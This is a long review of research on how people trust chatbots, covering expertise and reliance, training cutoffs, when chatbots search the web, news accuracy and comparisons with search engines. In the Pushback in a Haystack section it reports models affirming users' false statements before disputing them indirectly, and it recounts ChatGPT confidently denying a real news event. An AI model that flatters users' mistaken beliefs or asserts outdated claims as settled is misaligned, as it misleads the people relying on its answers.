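| Verdict and highlighting | 20.2% | 9.9% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 16.0% | 8.3% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

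With three of the four AI displays, the tutors underrelied significantly more than the public and overrelied significantly less. The groups did not differ significantly when they saw the verdict with written reasoning only, or when they worked without AI. Across all participants, written reasoning reduced underreliance and increased overreliance. This fits Yaniv's explanation, since people could weigh the written reasoning against their own, but Chen and colleagues did not test why written reasoning had these effects.

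Averaged over the four AI displays, the tutors rejected 18.1% of right verdicts and 30.4% of wrong ones, a gap of about 12 points. The public rejected 10.8% and 20.4%, a gap of about 10 points. (Chen and colleagues' own averages for right verdicts, 19.5% for the tutors and 13.1% for the public, also count the display without AI.) The tutors mostly rejected more verdicts of both kinds and were hardly better at telling which ones to reject. Because the AI was right four times out of five, this made them less accurate overall.

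Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts, but without AI the tutors judged 69.6% of comments correctly and the public 71.4%. The training module may have removed any advantage the tutors started with. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 against the public's 39, which could have affected how they used the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who have reason to feel expert than about people who know more.

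### When an override is likely to be right

Suppose a user knows a topic well and answers 90% of yes/no questions on it correctly. The chatbot is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong on the questions it gets wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If u is her accuracy and c the chatbot's, the share of questions on which they disagree is

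u(1 − c) + c(1 − u) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14.

She is the one who is right on 4.5% of all questions, which is only 32% of the disagreements. With a less accurate chatbot the same user, knowing exactly as much, should trust herself more:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Share of questions on which they disagree | Share of disagreements in which the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 69% |
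| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% |
| 99% | 11% | 8% |

Even someone who knows a topic well should decide whether to override a chatbot by how accurate she is compared with it. Before she sees the chatbot's answer, she can reasonably be 90% sure of her own. If a chatbot that is 95% accurate then disagrees, she should think she is probably wrong. This is easy to miss because what she remembers about the topic hasn't changed.

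On a question she is surer of, such as her local library's opening hours, she might have a 99% chance of being right. When she disagreed with the same 95% accurate chatbot, she would then be right 84% of the time.

Users' and chatbots' errors are often correlated. Some questions are hard for everyone, and a popular misconception may be both in the user's memory and in the model's training data. Suppose the user is right 90% of the time and the chatbot 95%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one question in 200. If both are wrong on 3 in 100 instead, then in every 100 questions the user alone is wrong on seven and the chatbot alone is wrong on two. They disagree on those nine questions, and the user is right on 22% of them, compared with 32% if their errors were independent.

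The chatbot is still more likely to be right than she is when their errors are correlated, because the cases where only she is wrong always outnumber the cases where only the chatbot is wrong by five in 100. Correlation makes disagreements rarer, and the chatbot is right in a larger share of them. It also makes agreement less reassuring, since an answer they agree on is wrong about one time in 30 with this much overlap, compared with about one time in 170 if their errors were independent.

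In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors and GPT-4 tended to misjudge the same comments. Tutors working without AI misjudged 25% of the comments that GPT-4 got right and 52% of those it got wrong. These figures imply that a tutor's own judgement would have differed from GPT-4's on about 30% of comments and been right in about a third of those cases. A tutor with no better way to tell when their own judgement was right should have accepted GPT-4's answer whenever they disagreed.

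If a question has more than two possible answers, the user and the chatbot can disagree and both be wrong, so a disagreement is a stronger reason to look the answer up than it would be if there were only two.

### Knowledge and conviction

People who are sure but mistaken can discount advice just as heavily as people who know. Studies of expertise don't always separate these groups. Yaniv measured knowledge by how accurate people's first estimates were, while Wolczynski and colleagues asked people how expert they thought they were.

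A first answer can influence people even when they have no expertise to base it on. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked members of the public to judge from images whether skin lesions were cancerous. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the answer of an image classifier that was right on 12 of the 15 cases. When they disagreed with the classifier, their willingness to switch varied widely and depended partly on their first answer. Cao and colleagues link this to a preference for false alarms over missed cancers. Someone with that preference could reasonably keep the answer "cancer" while thinking it less likely to be right, because missing a cancer would be the worse mistake.

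In Lim and colleagues' forum game, participants who were confident about a topic often used the chatbot to reinforce their existing views. One said they mainly asked it to confirm facts they already believed, and wouldn't use it at all on a topic they knew. Another, who felt familiar with the topic, consulted the chatbot mostly at the start. But Lim and colleagues did not measure whether the confident participants knew more than the others, so their confidence may have been justified. The chatbot was also fairly weak even for its time, and some of the topics, such as whether to legalise euthanasia, were matters of opinion.

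Preconceptions can protect people from bad advice. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes people who consulted a chatbot about computer security and rejected advice that didn't fit what they already assumed. One participant received bad advice about encrypting a device and asked how to encrypt it anyway. Another said the chatbot was wrong until they guided it to the correct answer. The same habit would lead someone with a mistaken assumption to reject good advice.

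Prior knowledge doesn't always make people more sceptical. In *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 students at a US business school who had just learned about the internet and the electricity grid, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. Several said that what they already knew about a topic affected their trust in ChatGPT. One student trusted it more when they had some background in the topic, because otherwise they could never tell whether it was wrong.

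A knowledgeable person can trust a chatbot more and still override it more often, because being able to catch its mistakes makes it safer to use. The interviews can't show how common this attitude is, since Divekar and colleagues chose students who rated themselves as skilled with AI and included themes that only one student had raised.

### Putting a false belief in the question

Users who include a belief in their question may never find out that the chatbot's answer would contradict it if they asked directly. For example, a student might ask for search terms on the "fact" that sunspots increase every hundred years. The sunspot cycle takes about 11 years, but the chatbot can supply the terms without mentioning this.

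*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to false statements in five languages. The researchers took the statements from a large set of exam-style questions and either asked directly whether a statement was true or included it in a request for help from a student or a professor. The models disputed the statement in 65.3% of their replies to the requests for help. In 29.4% of these replies, they both disputed and affirmed it, for example by calling it insightful and then suggesting that it was an oversimplification. They usually put the affirmation first.

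The models also disputed a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend. When they did dispute a statement, they tended to be less direct with a professor than with a student. People who present themselves as experts may therefore get gentler corrections, although they are also the most likely to discount those corrections.

In a second part of the study, 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. Among the English and German speakers, only replies that said outright that the statement was wrong reliably lowered the ratings. Even after these replies, participants rated the statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time in English and 43.8% in German, compared with about 29% in both languages after replies that disputed the statement indirectly. Among the Chinese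 speakers, ratings changed reliably only after replies that first affirmed the statement and then disputed it indirectly.

This is better evidence that people miss corrections than that they resist them. The researchers supplied the false statements, so participants had no long-held belief to defend. The replies to requests for help averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained the correction. Participants also had to pick out search terms as they read, which may have distracted them.

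Even so, a chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence that a belief is true when the user stated that belief in the question. The reply then depends partly on what the user said, so the chatbot is more likely to repeat the user's mistake, as with the correlated errors above. It is safer to ask "How often do sunspots increase?" or to ask directly whether the belief is true.

### Errors in one's own field and trust in others

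The novelist Michael Crichton suggested that people who find many mistakes in a newspaper story on a subject they know will still believe the next story, on a subject they don't know. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after a conversation with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Nielsen applies the idea to chatbots in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, writing that people read a bad answer with exasperation, then open a new chat and trust the next one.

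No experiment seems to have tested this with chatbots, so it remains a conjecture. The nearest evidence is mixed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how encountering hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, had affected their trust in language models. Of the respondents, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant drop. These answers don't separate topics people knew from topics they didn't. One respondent described the opposite of amnesia, saying they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about.

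The experts in *SpheriCity* also generalised from the errors they noticed, but only to other answers about the same reports. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. If the same holds for chatbots, people should remember errors. The finding doesn't show whether a bad reputation in one field carries over to another.

It is also unclear whether finding errors in their own field should make specialists trust a chatbot less on other topics. They probably ask harder questions in their own field, and a chatbot that gets the membership of an obscure programme wrong may still be reliable on osmosis. But specialists also notice more of the errors in their own field, so they may think a chatbot is more accurate elsewhere only because they miss its mistakes there.

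An experiment could test the conjecture by showing specialists chatbot answers in their own field. A randomly chosen half of the specialists would see answers with errors, and the other half would see only correct ones. All of them would then decide whether to accept each of several answers, some right and some wrong, in a field they didn't know. If Crichton's idea applies to chatbots, the specialists who had seen errors would accept about as many of these answers as those who hadn't.

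## How the age of a topic affects trust and accuracy

People who don't know enough to judge a chatbot's answer may still know whether the topic is old or new. A common rule of thumb is to trust chatbots on long-settled matters, such as when the Suez Canal opened, and doubt them on recent ones, such as who won yesterday's election. This was good advice for early chatbots, which couldn't search the web, but it now makes people too wary of recent news that a chatbot has looked up and too trusting of old facts that have since changed.

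### Where the rule comes from

At first, ChatGPT answered only from its training data, and its replies often mentioned this. *CORE-GPT* (2023) quotes a typical disclaimer, which gives a "knowledge cutoff in September 2021" and says the model has no real-time information. *Will ChatGPT and Related AI-Tools Alter the Future of the Geosciences* (2023) warned petroleum engineers that ChatGPT had no information about the war in Ukraine.

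*On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) reports an exchange from September 2024 in which ChatGPT-o1 was asked how reliable its answers were. It replied that they were "generally dependable" on well-established facts in areas like history and science, but that it might lack information about anything after October 2023.

There is little direct evidence that users follow the rule. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend visit. Several thought that Copilot was good at finding established attractions but poor at finding what was currently popular. One expected it to suggest places that people had written a lot about, like the British Museum.

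This resembles the rule, but participants reasoned differently. Most believed that Copilot searched the web and summarised the results, and the researchers had shown them at the start that it could fetch the day's weather. Participants doubted its answers about trends because they thought it didn't draw on TikTok or Instagram, where they would have looked themselves.

Participants in a pilot study, *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge* (2024), complained that ChatGPT's information was less current than Google's. In Lim and colleagues' forum game, the participant who noticed the wrong figure for Singapore's economy then asked the chatbot what year it was. When it answered 2022, the participant concluded that it was unsuitable for important decisions. None of these studies compared how often people accept answers about old and recent matters, so people may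 give the rule as advice more often than they follow it.

### Four cases

How well the rule works depends on how old the topic is, whether the chatbot searches, and whether the fact has changed.

| Case | Example | What the rule advises | What the chatbot has to work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event well before the cutoff | The opening of the Suez Canal | Accept | Plenty of training text |
| An event after the cutoff, with web retrieval | Yesterday's election result, looked up | Doubt | The pages it finds |
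| An event after the cutoff, without retrieval | The same result, not looked up | Doubt | Older text and guesswork |
| An old fact that has since changed | A country's president, a safety limit | Accept | Text that gives the former answer, unless it searches |

The rule works well for famous facts that rarely or never change. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI search systems on the capitals of 249 countries and territories. A version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search got every answer right without searching once. The only error came from Google's AI Overviews, which gave Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. Answers about old facts that few people have written about are less reliable.

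Under the rule, answers about events after the cutoff are equally doubtful whether or not the chatbot searches, but searching makes them much more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about the day's US and Canadian news, with web search on and then off. The chatbots got between 89% and 97% right with search and between 51% and 61% without it. Even without search, they beat the 20% expected from guessing among the five options, partly because many questions concerned new developments in stories already covered in their training data.

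Chatbots can still get older topics wrong when the facts have changed. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood required intervention. A February 2024 European Union rule had made that level the legal limit, but the model relied on older US standards with higher thresholds and did not warn that its information might be out of date.

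Few people would think of lead poisoning as a recent topic, even though exposure limits can change. Similarly, "Who is the president of Venezuela?" sounds much like "What is the capital of Venezuela?", and nothing in the wording shows that the first answer is far more likely to have changed. Knowing the topic may not help either, since a safety officer who learned the old lead limit would get the same outdated limit from the chatbot.

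### Effective cutoffs

The rule also assumes that a model's knowledge ends at a definite date. Developers often state a cutoff date, but the effective cutoff, when the model's knowledge actually starts to decline, can be quite different.

To measure effective cutoffs, Pęzik and colleagues wrote a test called LLMLagBench, with 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, or about seven per week. They tried to include only questions that nobody could have answered before the news came out, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The models had to answer from memory or write "I don't know". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

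The researchers put the scores in date order and used an algorithm to find sudden drops in the average. The algorithm divides the timeline into segments so that the scores in each segment stay as close as possible to the segment's average. A penalty for each extra division keeps it from marking every run of bad answers as a cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff given by the model when asked | Drops detected |
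|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

These models are no longer current, so the gaps between the dates matter more than the dates themselves. Asking a chatbot for its cutoff is unreliable. OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years before the drop in its scores and almost three years before OpenAI's stated cutoff.

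Some models' knowledge seems to drop in stages as events get more recent. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. They also cite earlier research that found a lot of outdated material in newer collections of web pages.

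Different training stages may not be the whole explanation. Models from nine developers, including Google, Meta and Amazon, show a drop in the same month, February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have independently ended a stage of training then, so the cause may be web data that they shared or the questions themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer 47% of the time after February 2023, up from 29% before, so its scores may underestimate its knowledge.

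Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its second drop, which would at least have warned the user. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions about events after its drop and averaged 0.19 out of 2, so most of the answers it gave must have been wrong.

### The decision to search

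A chatbot with web search can make up for an early training cutoff, but it doesn't search for every question. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, explains that searching costs money and slows the reply. Companies therefore use automated systems that decide from the question and its context whether to search. They don't disclose how these systems work.

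Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when five commercial models search. They wrote 200 questions with widely known answers, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms, and 200 about details in news stories from 17 and 18 November 2025. As far as the researchers knew, those dates were after the models' training cutoffs. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "not enough information". Each model could use its own company's search tool.

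| Model | Searched on well-known questions | Searched on news questions | News questions right, with search available | News questions right, without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 83% | 37% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 83% | 24% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 42% | 39% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast almost always searched when a question required it and rarely searched otherwise. Mistral Small was right 38 of the 39 times it searched, but it did not search on 152 news questions. It answered "not enough information" to 90 of these, although its search tool could have supplied it.

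The models searched more often when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "current". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of these questions and 82% of the others, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%.

This is a particular problem for old facts that have changed, because people tend to ask about them without mentioning a date. Nothing then suggests a recent change, so the chatbot may give an outdated answer and the user may accept it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan didn't test such facts, but Kirsten and colleagues found a similar failure on a question about a recent death. When they entered "ricky hatton cause of death" in September 2025, the version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search reported that the boxer was still alive.

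Pathirage and Srijomkwan call their study preliminary, and it has several flaws. The table leaves out the other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the researchers couldn't reliably tell when they had searched. Most of the models were told to search only for current or obscure information, but because of a coding error, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction. Some of the answers marked as correct were wrong, and others were easy to guess. When models without a search tool answered a news question, they were right at least 69% of the time. The researchers also asked each question only once. The models were small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how often the leading chatbots search now.

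### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The search service Perplexity also denied it, stating that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and suggesting that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation.

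Wired attributed these errors to the chatbots' knowledge cutoffs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom it consulted, took a similar view, writing in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past". A couple of hours later, he found that ChatGPT no longer made the error and assumed OpenAI had patched it.

The Tow Center disagreed after it put Wired's question to ChatGPT on 5 January and ChatGPT, this time, searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had been able to find the right answer all along but did not do so consistently. A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a different explanation for Perplexity's own error, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that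 the system had used less computing power on the answer.

A single repeat of the question isn't much evidence, especially since OpenAI could have changed something and there were many more news reports to find by then. But Claude's reply to Wired on the day of the events supports the Tow Center. According to Wired's account, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first wrote that neither event had happened as of its January 2025 cutoff. It then searched, listed ten news sources and described the morning's events correctly. Claude's training data were no more useful than ChatGPT's for this question, so the correct answer came from the search.

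Both explanations are partly right, because old training data made the answer wrong and the chatbot didn't search for newer information that could have corrected it. If the training cutoff were the only cause, people should never ask a chatbot about breaking news, but if the main problem is inconsistent searching, they need to check each time whether the chatbot has searched. Even after a correct answer, the next may be wrong. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that called for a yes, a no or neither, up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes.

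ChatGPT's answer would have done the most harm to someone who had heard only a rumour of the capture and wanted to check it, because the answer denied a true report and attributed the rumour to sensational headlines and social media.

### How accurate chatbots are on the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues ran the most thorough test of chatbots on very recent events. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated 150 questions from that day's BBC News stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question was about a detail, such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation, and had five possible answers. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search available.

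| Chatbot | Correct answers | Replies citing at least one web page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

The best chatbots got about one in 20 questions about same-day events wrong. Suzgun and colleagues report that the best systems in 2022 answered about 60% of questions correctly on a comparable but somewhat easier test. A user who dismissed everything a chatbot said about today's news would now reject far more right answers than wrong ones.

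Real users would probably see more errors than this, because they don't supply a list of possible answers. When the researchers asked their questions without the options on one day in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Many questions also stated the date, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results suggest that this makes a search more likely. The BBC is also easier to find on the web than a local newspaper.

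Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the right Hindi article and relied on English pages about the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi story reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots gave the 10% to 12% figure found in English sources. When answering questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. The gap was partly due to the Hindi service carrying more local stories, which were harder in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

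Chatbots that cited pages more often were not consistently more accurate. GPT-5 cited pages in almost every reply but ranked fifth of the six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them least often and ranked third. Across all the chatbots, 72% of the errors arose because the system found nothing relevant or found a page on the same topic with different details. Errors of the second kind are hard to catch because the answer may match the cited page perfectly.

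The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. The researchers altered details in some of the English questions, such as by crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation, and added an "insufficient information" option. The accuracy of the four chatbots they tested fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Some of these errors would do little harm, such as giving the right statistic without noticing the wrong source. Chatbots do reject some falsehoods, and they mostly debunked foreign propaganda in a test described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026).

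McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR on a more recent study, which tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on voting rules before the US elections of November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers collected in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date on one question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

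In one answer, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Voter registration is an old topic, but the dates change with every election, and people who have voted before may think the rules are settled. The published figures don't separate errors caused by old training data from those caused by chatbots misreading current pages.

### Better signs than age

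The age of a topic is still a useful cue when a chatbot hasn't searched. If an event is a few weeks old, an answer from training data is probably a guess. When the topic is older, it helps to ask whether the answer could have changed since the chatbot's training. Presidents, exposure limits and registration deadlines can change, unlike the year the Suez Canal opened.

If the answer could have changed, the user should look for signs of a search. Some chatbots show a message while they search. For example, Copilot showed participants in Seymour and colleagues' study that it was "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho".

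Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results give a rough idea of how much searching helps. On news questions, the three models in the table above gave wrong answers 2% of the time after a search (7 of 354) and 27% of the time without one (24 of 88), excluding replies of "not enough information". Mistral Small gave 20 of the 24 wrong answers without a search, but the other two models were also wrong more often when they hadn't searched. On the well-known questions, all three were right about 99% of the time and almost never searched, so a missing search is no cause for concern when the answer can't have changed.

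A search can also turn up an old page, which is no better than old training data. Users can check the page's date and look for phrases such as "as of late 2025" in Perplexity's answer about Maduro, which a reader in January 2026 could have taken as a warning. If there is no sign of a search, the user can ask for one or add the year to the question. Questions that mentioned a date prompted more searches in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, although the researchers didn't try the same question with and without a date.

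If a chatbot gives Friday as an application deadline, a link to the agency's notice from this month is a much better reason to believe it than the agency having taken applications for decades. If the notice is from last year, Friday may have been last year's deadline.

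## How people compare chatbots with search engines

Someone who wants to know when applications close could also type the question into a search engine. A traditional results page lists several web pages, each with a title, an address and a line or two of text. Suppose the agency's notice gives Monday, while a local newspaper and an old forum post give Friday. The reader can see that the dates differ and can see who published each page. They may settle on Monday without opening any of the pages.

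A chatbot gives a single answer. If it draws on three pages that give different dates, the reader sees only the date in the answer unless the chatbot mentions the disagreement. Biswas and Lin point out that a chatbot can make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence in one reply, which makes it hard to separate the source from the summary. Links help readers separate the two, and participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they found news organisations, government websites and academic papers credible.

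Comparing sources takes effort and some skill, and many search engine users do little of it. *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that users often see higher-ranked results as more credible. Someone who reads only the top result also relies on a single answer, but can at least see where it came from.

### Perceived gatekeeping

Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, held interviews and a focus group with 14 people. They concluded that people's trust in an online source depends mainly on perceived gatekeeping and perceived completeness. Perceived gatekeeping is a user's belief that someone or something filters out bad information before it reaches them, as an editor would. Perceived completeness is the belief that the source has given them everything they need.

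Two of the researchers gave examples in Penn State News' *Q&A*. Participants trusted Wikipedia because anyone can edit it, and they expected somebody to correct mistakes. They liked the variety of Google's results and saw its ad labels as a sign that the company was trying to be open. Enjoying the conversation with ChatGPT made them trust it more, but they doubted its information because it came without references.

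People can be wrong about how much gatekeeping there is. Google ranks web pages without checking each claim in them, and a mistake on a little-read Wikipedia page can survive for years. But even a mistaken belief about gatekeeping can lead someone to trust a sentence on one site and doubt the same sentence on another.

Jung and colleagues' study was small, and most participants were in higher education, where they had heard a lot about the faults of generative AI. The participants' doubts about missing references also apply less to current chatbots, which often cite web pages.

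### Why studies disagree about trust

Some of the earliest comparisons favoured ChatGPT. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Xu, Feng and Chen in which each participant used either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users reported more trust in the answers and enjoyed the experience more, but ChatGPT did worse on fact-checking tasks. The participants were not choosing between the tools, since nobody used both.

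Sun and colleagues had 21 people, mostly students, each look up three health questions with Google and three with a 2023 version of ChatGPT that couldn't search the web. The questions included how to lower one's heart rate and which diseases are airborne. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the information at 4.05 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google. In interviews, they praised ChatGPT's clear structure and direct answers, and about half complained about commercial content in Google's results.

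Yet participants were about equally willing to use either tool for health questions in future (3.52 for ChatGPT and 3.57 for Google). One participant had found that every article reference ChatGPT gave was wrong. The researchers did not check whether the answers people trusted were correct, so the higher ratings could reflect better information or just better writing.

*Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, by Mendel, Singh and colleagues, found no difference in trust between chatbots and search engines in a February 2024 survey of 281 Americans who used both for health questions. Respondents considered search engines more useful but thought chatbots were less biased and less likely to favour advertisers. The researchers suggest that these judgements cancelled out, because people may have thought that search engines were better informed but that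 chatbots served their interests better.

The result of a comparison may depend partly on which aspect of trust researchers ask about. *A new future of information retrieval?*, published by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes a large survey experiment by the school in which participants rated Google as more functional and reliable than ChatGPT but considered both equally helpful. A single question about trust would have combined these opinions.

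The result also depends on who is surveyed. Yazan and colleagues surveyed 173 Americans, of whom 113 used both Google and ChatGPT daily and 60 used only Google daily. They asked each person to rate both tools and then say which they trusted more.

| | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Google (out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.30 | 3.47 |
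| ChatGPT seems human-like (out of 5) | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| Trusted ChatGPT more | 58% | 17% |

These figures imply that about 44% of the whole sample trusted ChatGPT more. That share would have been lower if the survey had included fewer daily ChatGPT users, even if nobody had changed their mind. The daily users of both were also more inclined to say they would prefer ChatGPT for its ease of use despite incorrect or misleading information (3.54 out of 5, against 2.38). They may still have cared about accuracy but put ease first for everyday questions where a mistake would do little harm.

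The UK survey by Enock and Margetts covered a wider range of sources and people. In December 2025, respondents rated their trust in information from chatbots, search engines, experts, friends and family, newspapers and television, and social media. They trusted chatbots less than search engines on all six topics, from elections to personal relationships, but more than newspapers and television or social media. They also trusted experts more than chatbots on every topic, and friends and family more than chatbots on every topic except climate change.

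It is a little odd that chatbots ranked above newspapers, since a chatbot that searches the web often takes its information from newspapers. The survey grouped "newspapers and television" together, and respondents may have been thinking of tabloids or of newspapers' political leanings. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 93% had used a chatbot, so the sample was probably more comfortable with technology than the British public.

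As in Yazan and colleagues' survey, frequent users trusted chatbots more. Weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots at least somewhat were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents, depending on the topic. Regular use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more.

The British ranking doesn't contradict the ratings that Sun and colleagues collected, because it concerns sources in general and their ratings concern particular answers. Someone could find ChatGPT's explanation of allergies clearer and more convincing than anything they found through Google but still consider Google safer overall, because they have used it for years and can choose which site to believe.

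### The same text with two labels

In most of these studies, the chatbot and the search engine gave people different information, so a difference in trust could come from the tool or from the information. Li and Aral (2025) avoided this problem in *Human Trust in AI Search* by showing everyone the same text. The 4,927 Americans they recruited in March and April 2024 resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, except that too few were over 65.

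Participants read answers to nine queries, such as whether more gun control would affect crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews. One group saw them labeled as AI-created. A second group saw the same text styled as a Google featured snippet, a box at the top of the results that quotes an answer from a web page, and read that AI had not created it. Four more groups saw the AI label and an extra feature, such as reference links.

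After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five ratings to get a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

To check whether the differences between groups could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the group assignments in the data 500 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. The table compares each group with the one that saw AI-labelled text without extra features.

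| What people saw instead | Change in trust | How often chance gave as large a difference | Change in willingness to share | How often chance gave as large a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search label | +0.043 | 27% | +0.141 | 2% |
| AI label and reference links | +0.091 | 3% | +0.121 | 4% |
| AI label and uncertainty highlighting | −0.157 | Under 1% | −0.179 | Under 1% |
| AI label and other users' ratings | +0.018 | 64% | +0.022 | 68% |
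| AI label and an explanation of AI search | −0.011 | 77% | +0.011 | 85% |

People who saw the ordinary search label trusted the text slightly more, by about 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less on average. Their standard statistical test supports this, but the shuffling test does not, because more than a quarter of the shuffles produced a difference at least this large by chance. The standard test was probably too optimistic because each person gave nine ratings and it treated all 44,343 ratings as independent. The label had a larger effect on willingness to share, which was statistically significant in both tests, so people may hesitate to share AI text even when they believe it about as much as ordinary search text.

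When the researchers analysed each topic separately, the AI label clearly lowered trust only in the answer about government policy on inflation. That answer contained a serious mistake, because it recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation. The label may have made readers more alert to it. But the inflation result may also be chance, because the vaccine answer contained an error too and the label did not clearly lower trust in that answer.

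This experiment tests only the effect of the label, because people in the search group saw one box of text instead of a list of pages they could compare. The small difference suggests that people don't strongly object to text just because AI wrote it. It doesn't show that they would trust a chatbot's answer as much as several independent pages that agreed.

#### Links, highlighting and experience

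Reference links raised trust by about twice as much as the ordinary search label did. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which lowered trust by only 0.02 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other links in those answers still worked, so readers could have noticed the bad one only by trying it or looking closely at where it led.

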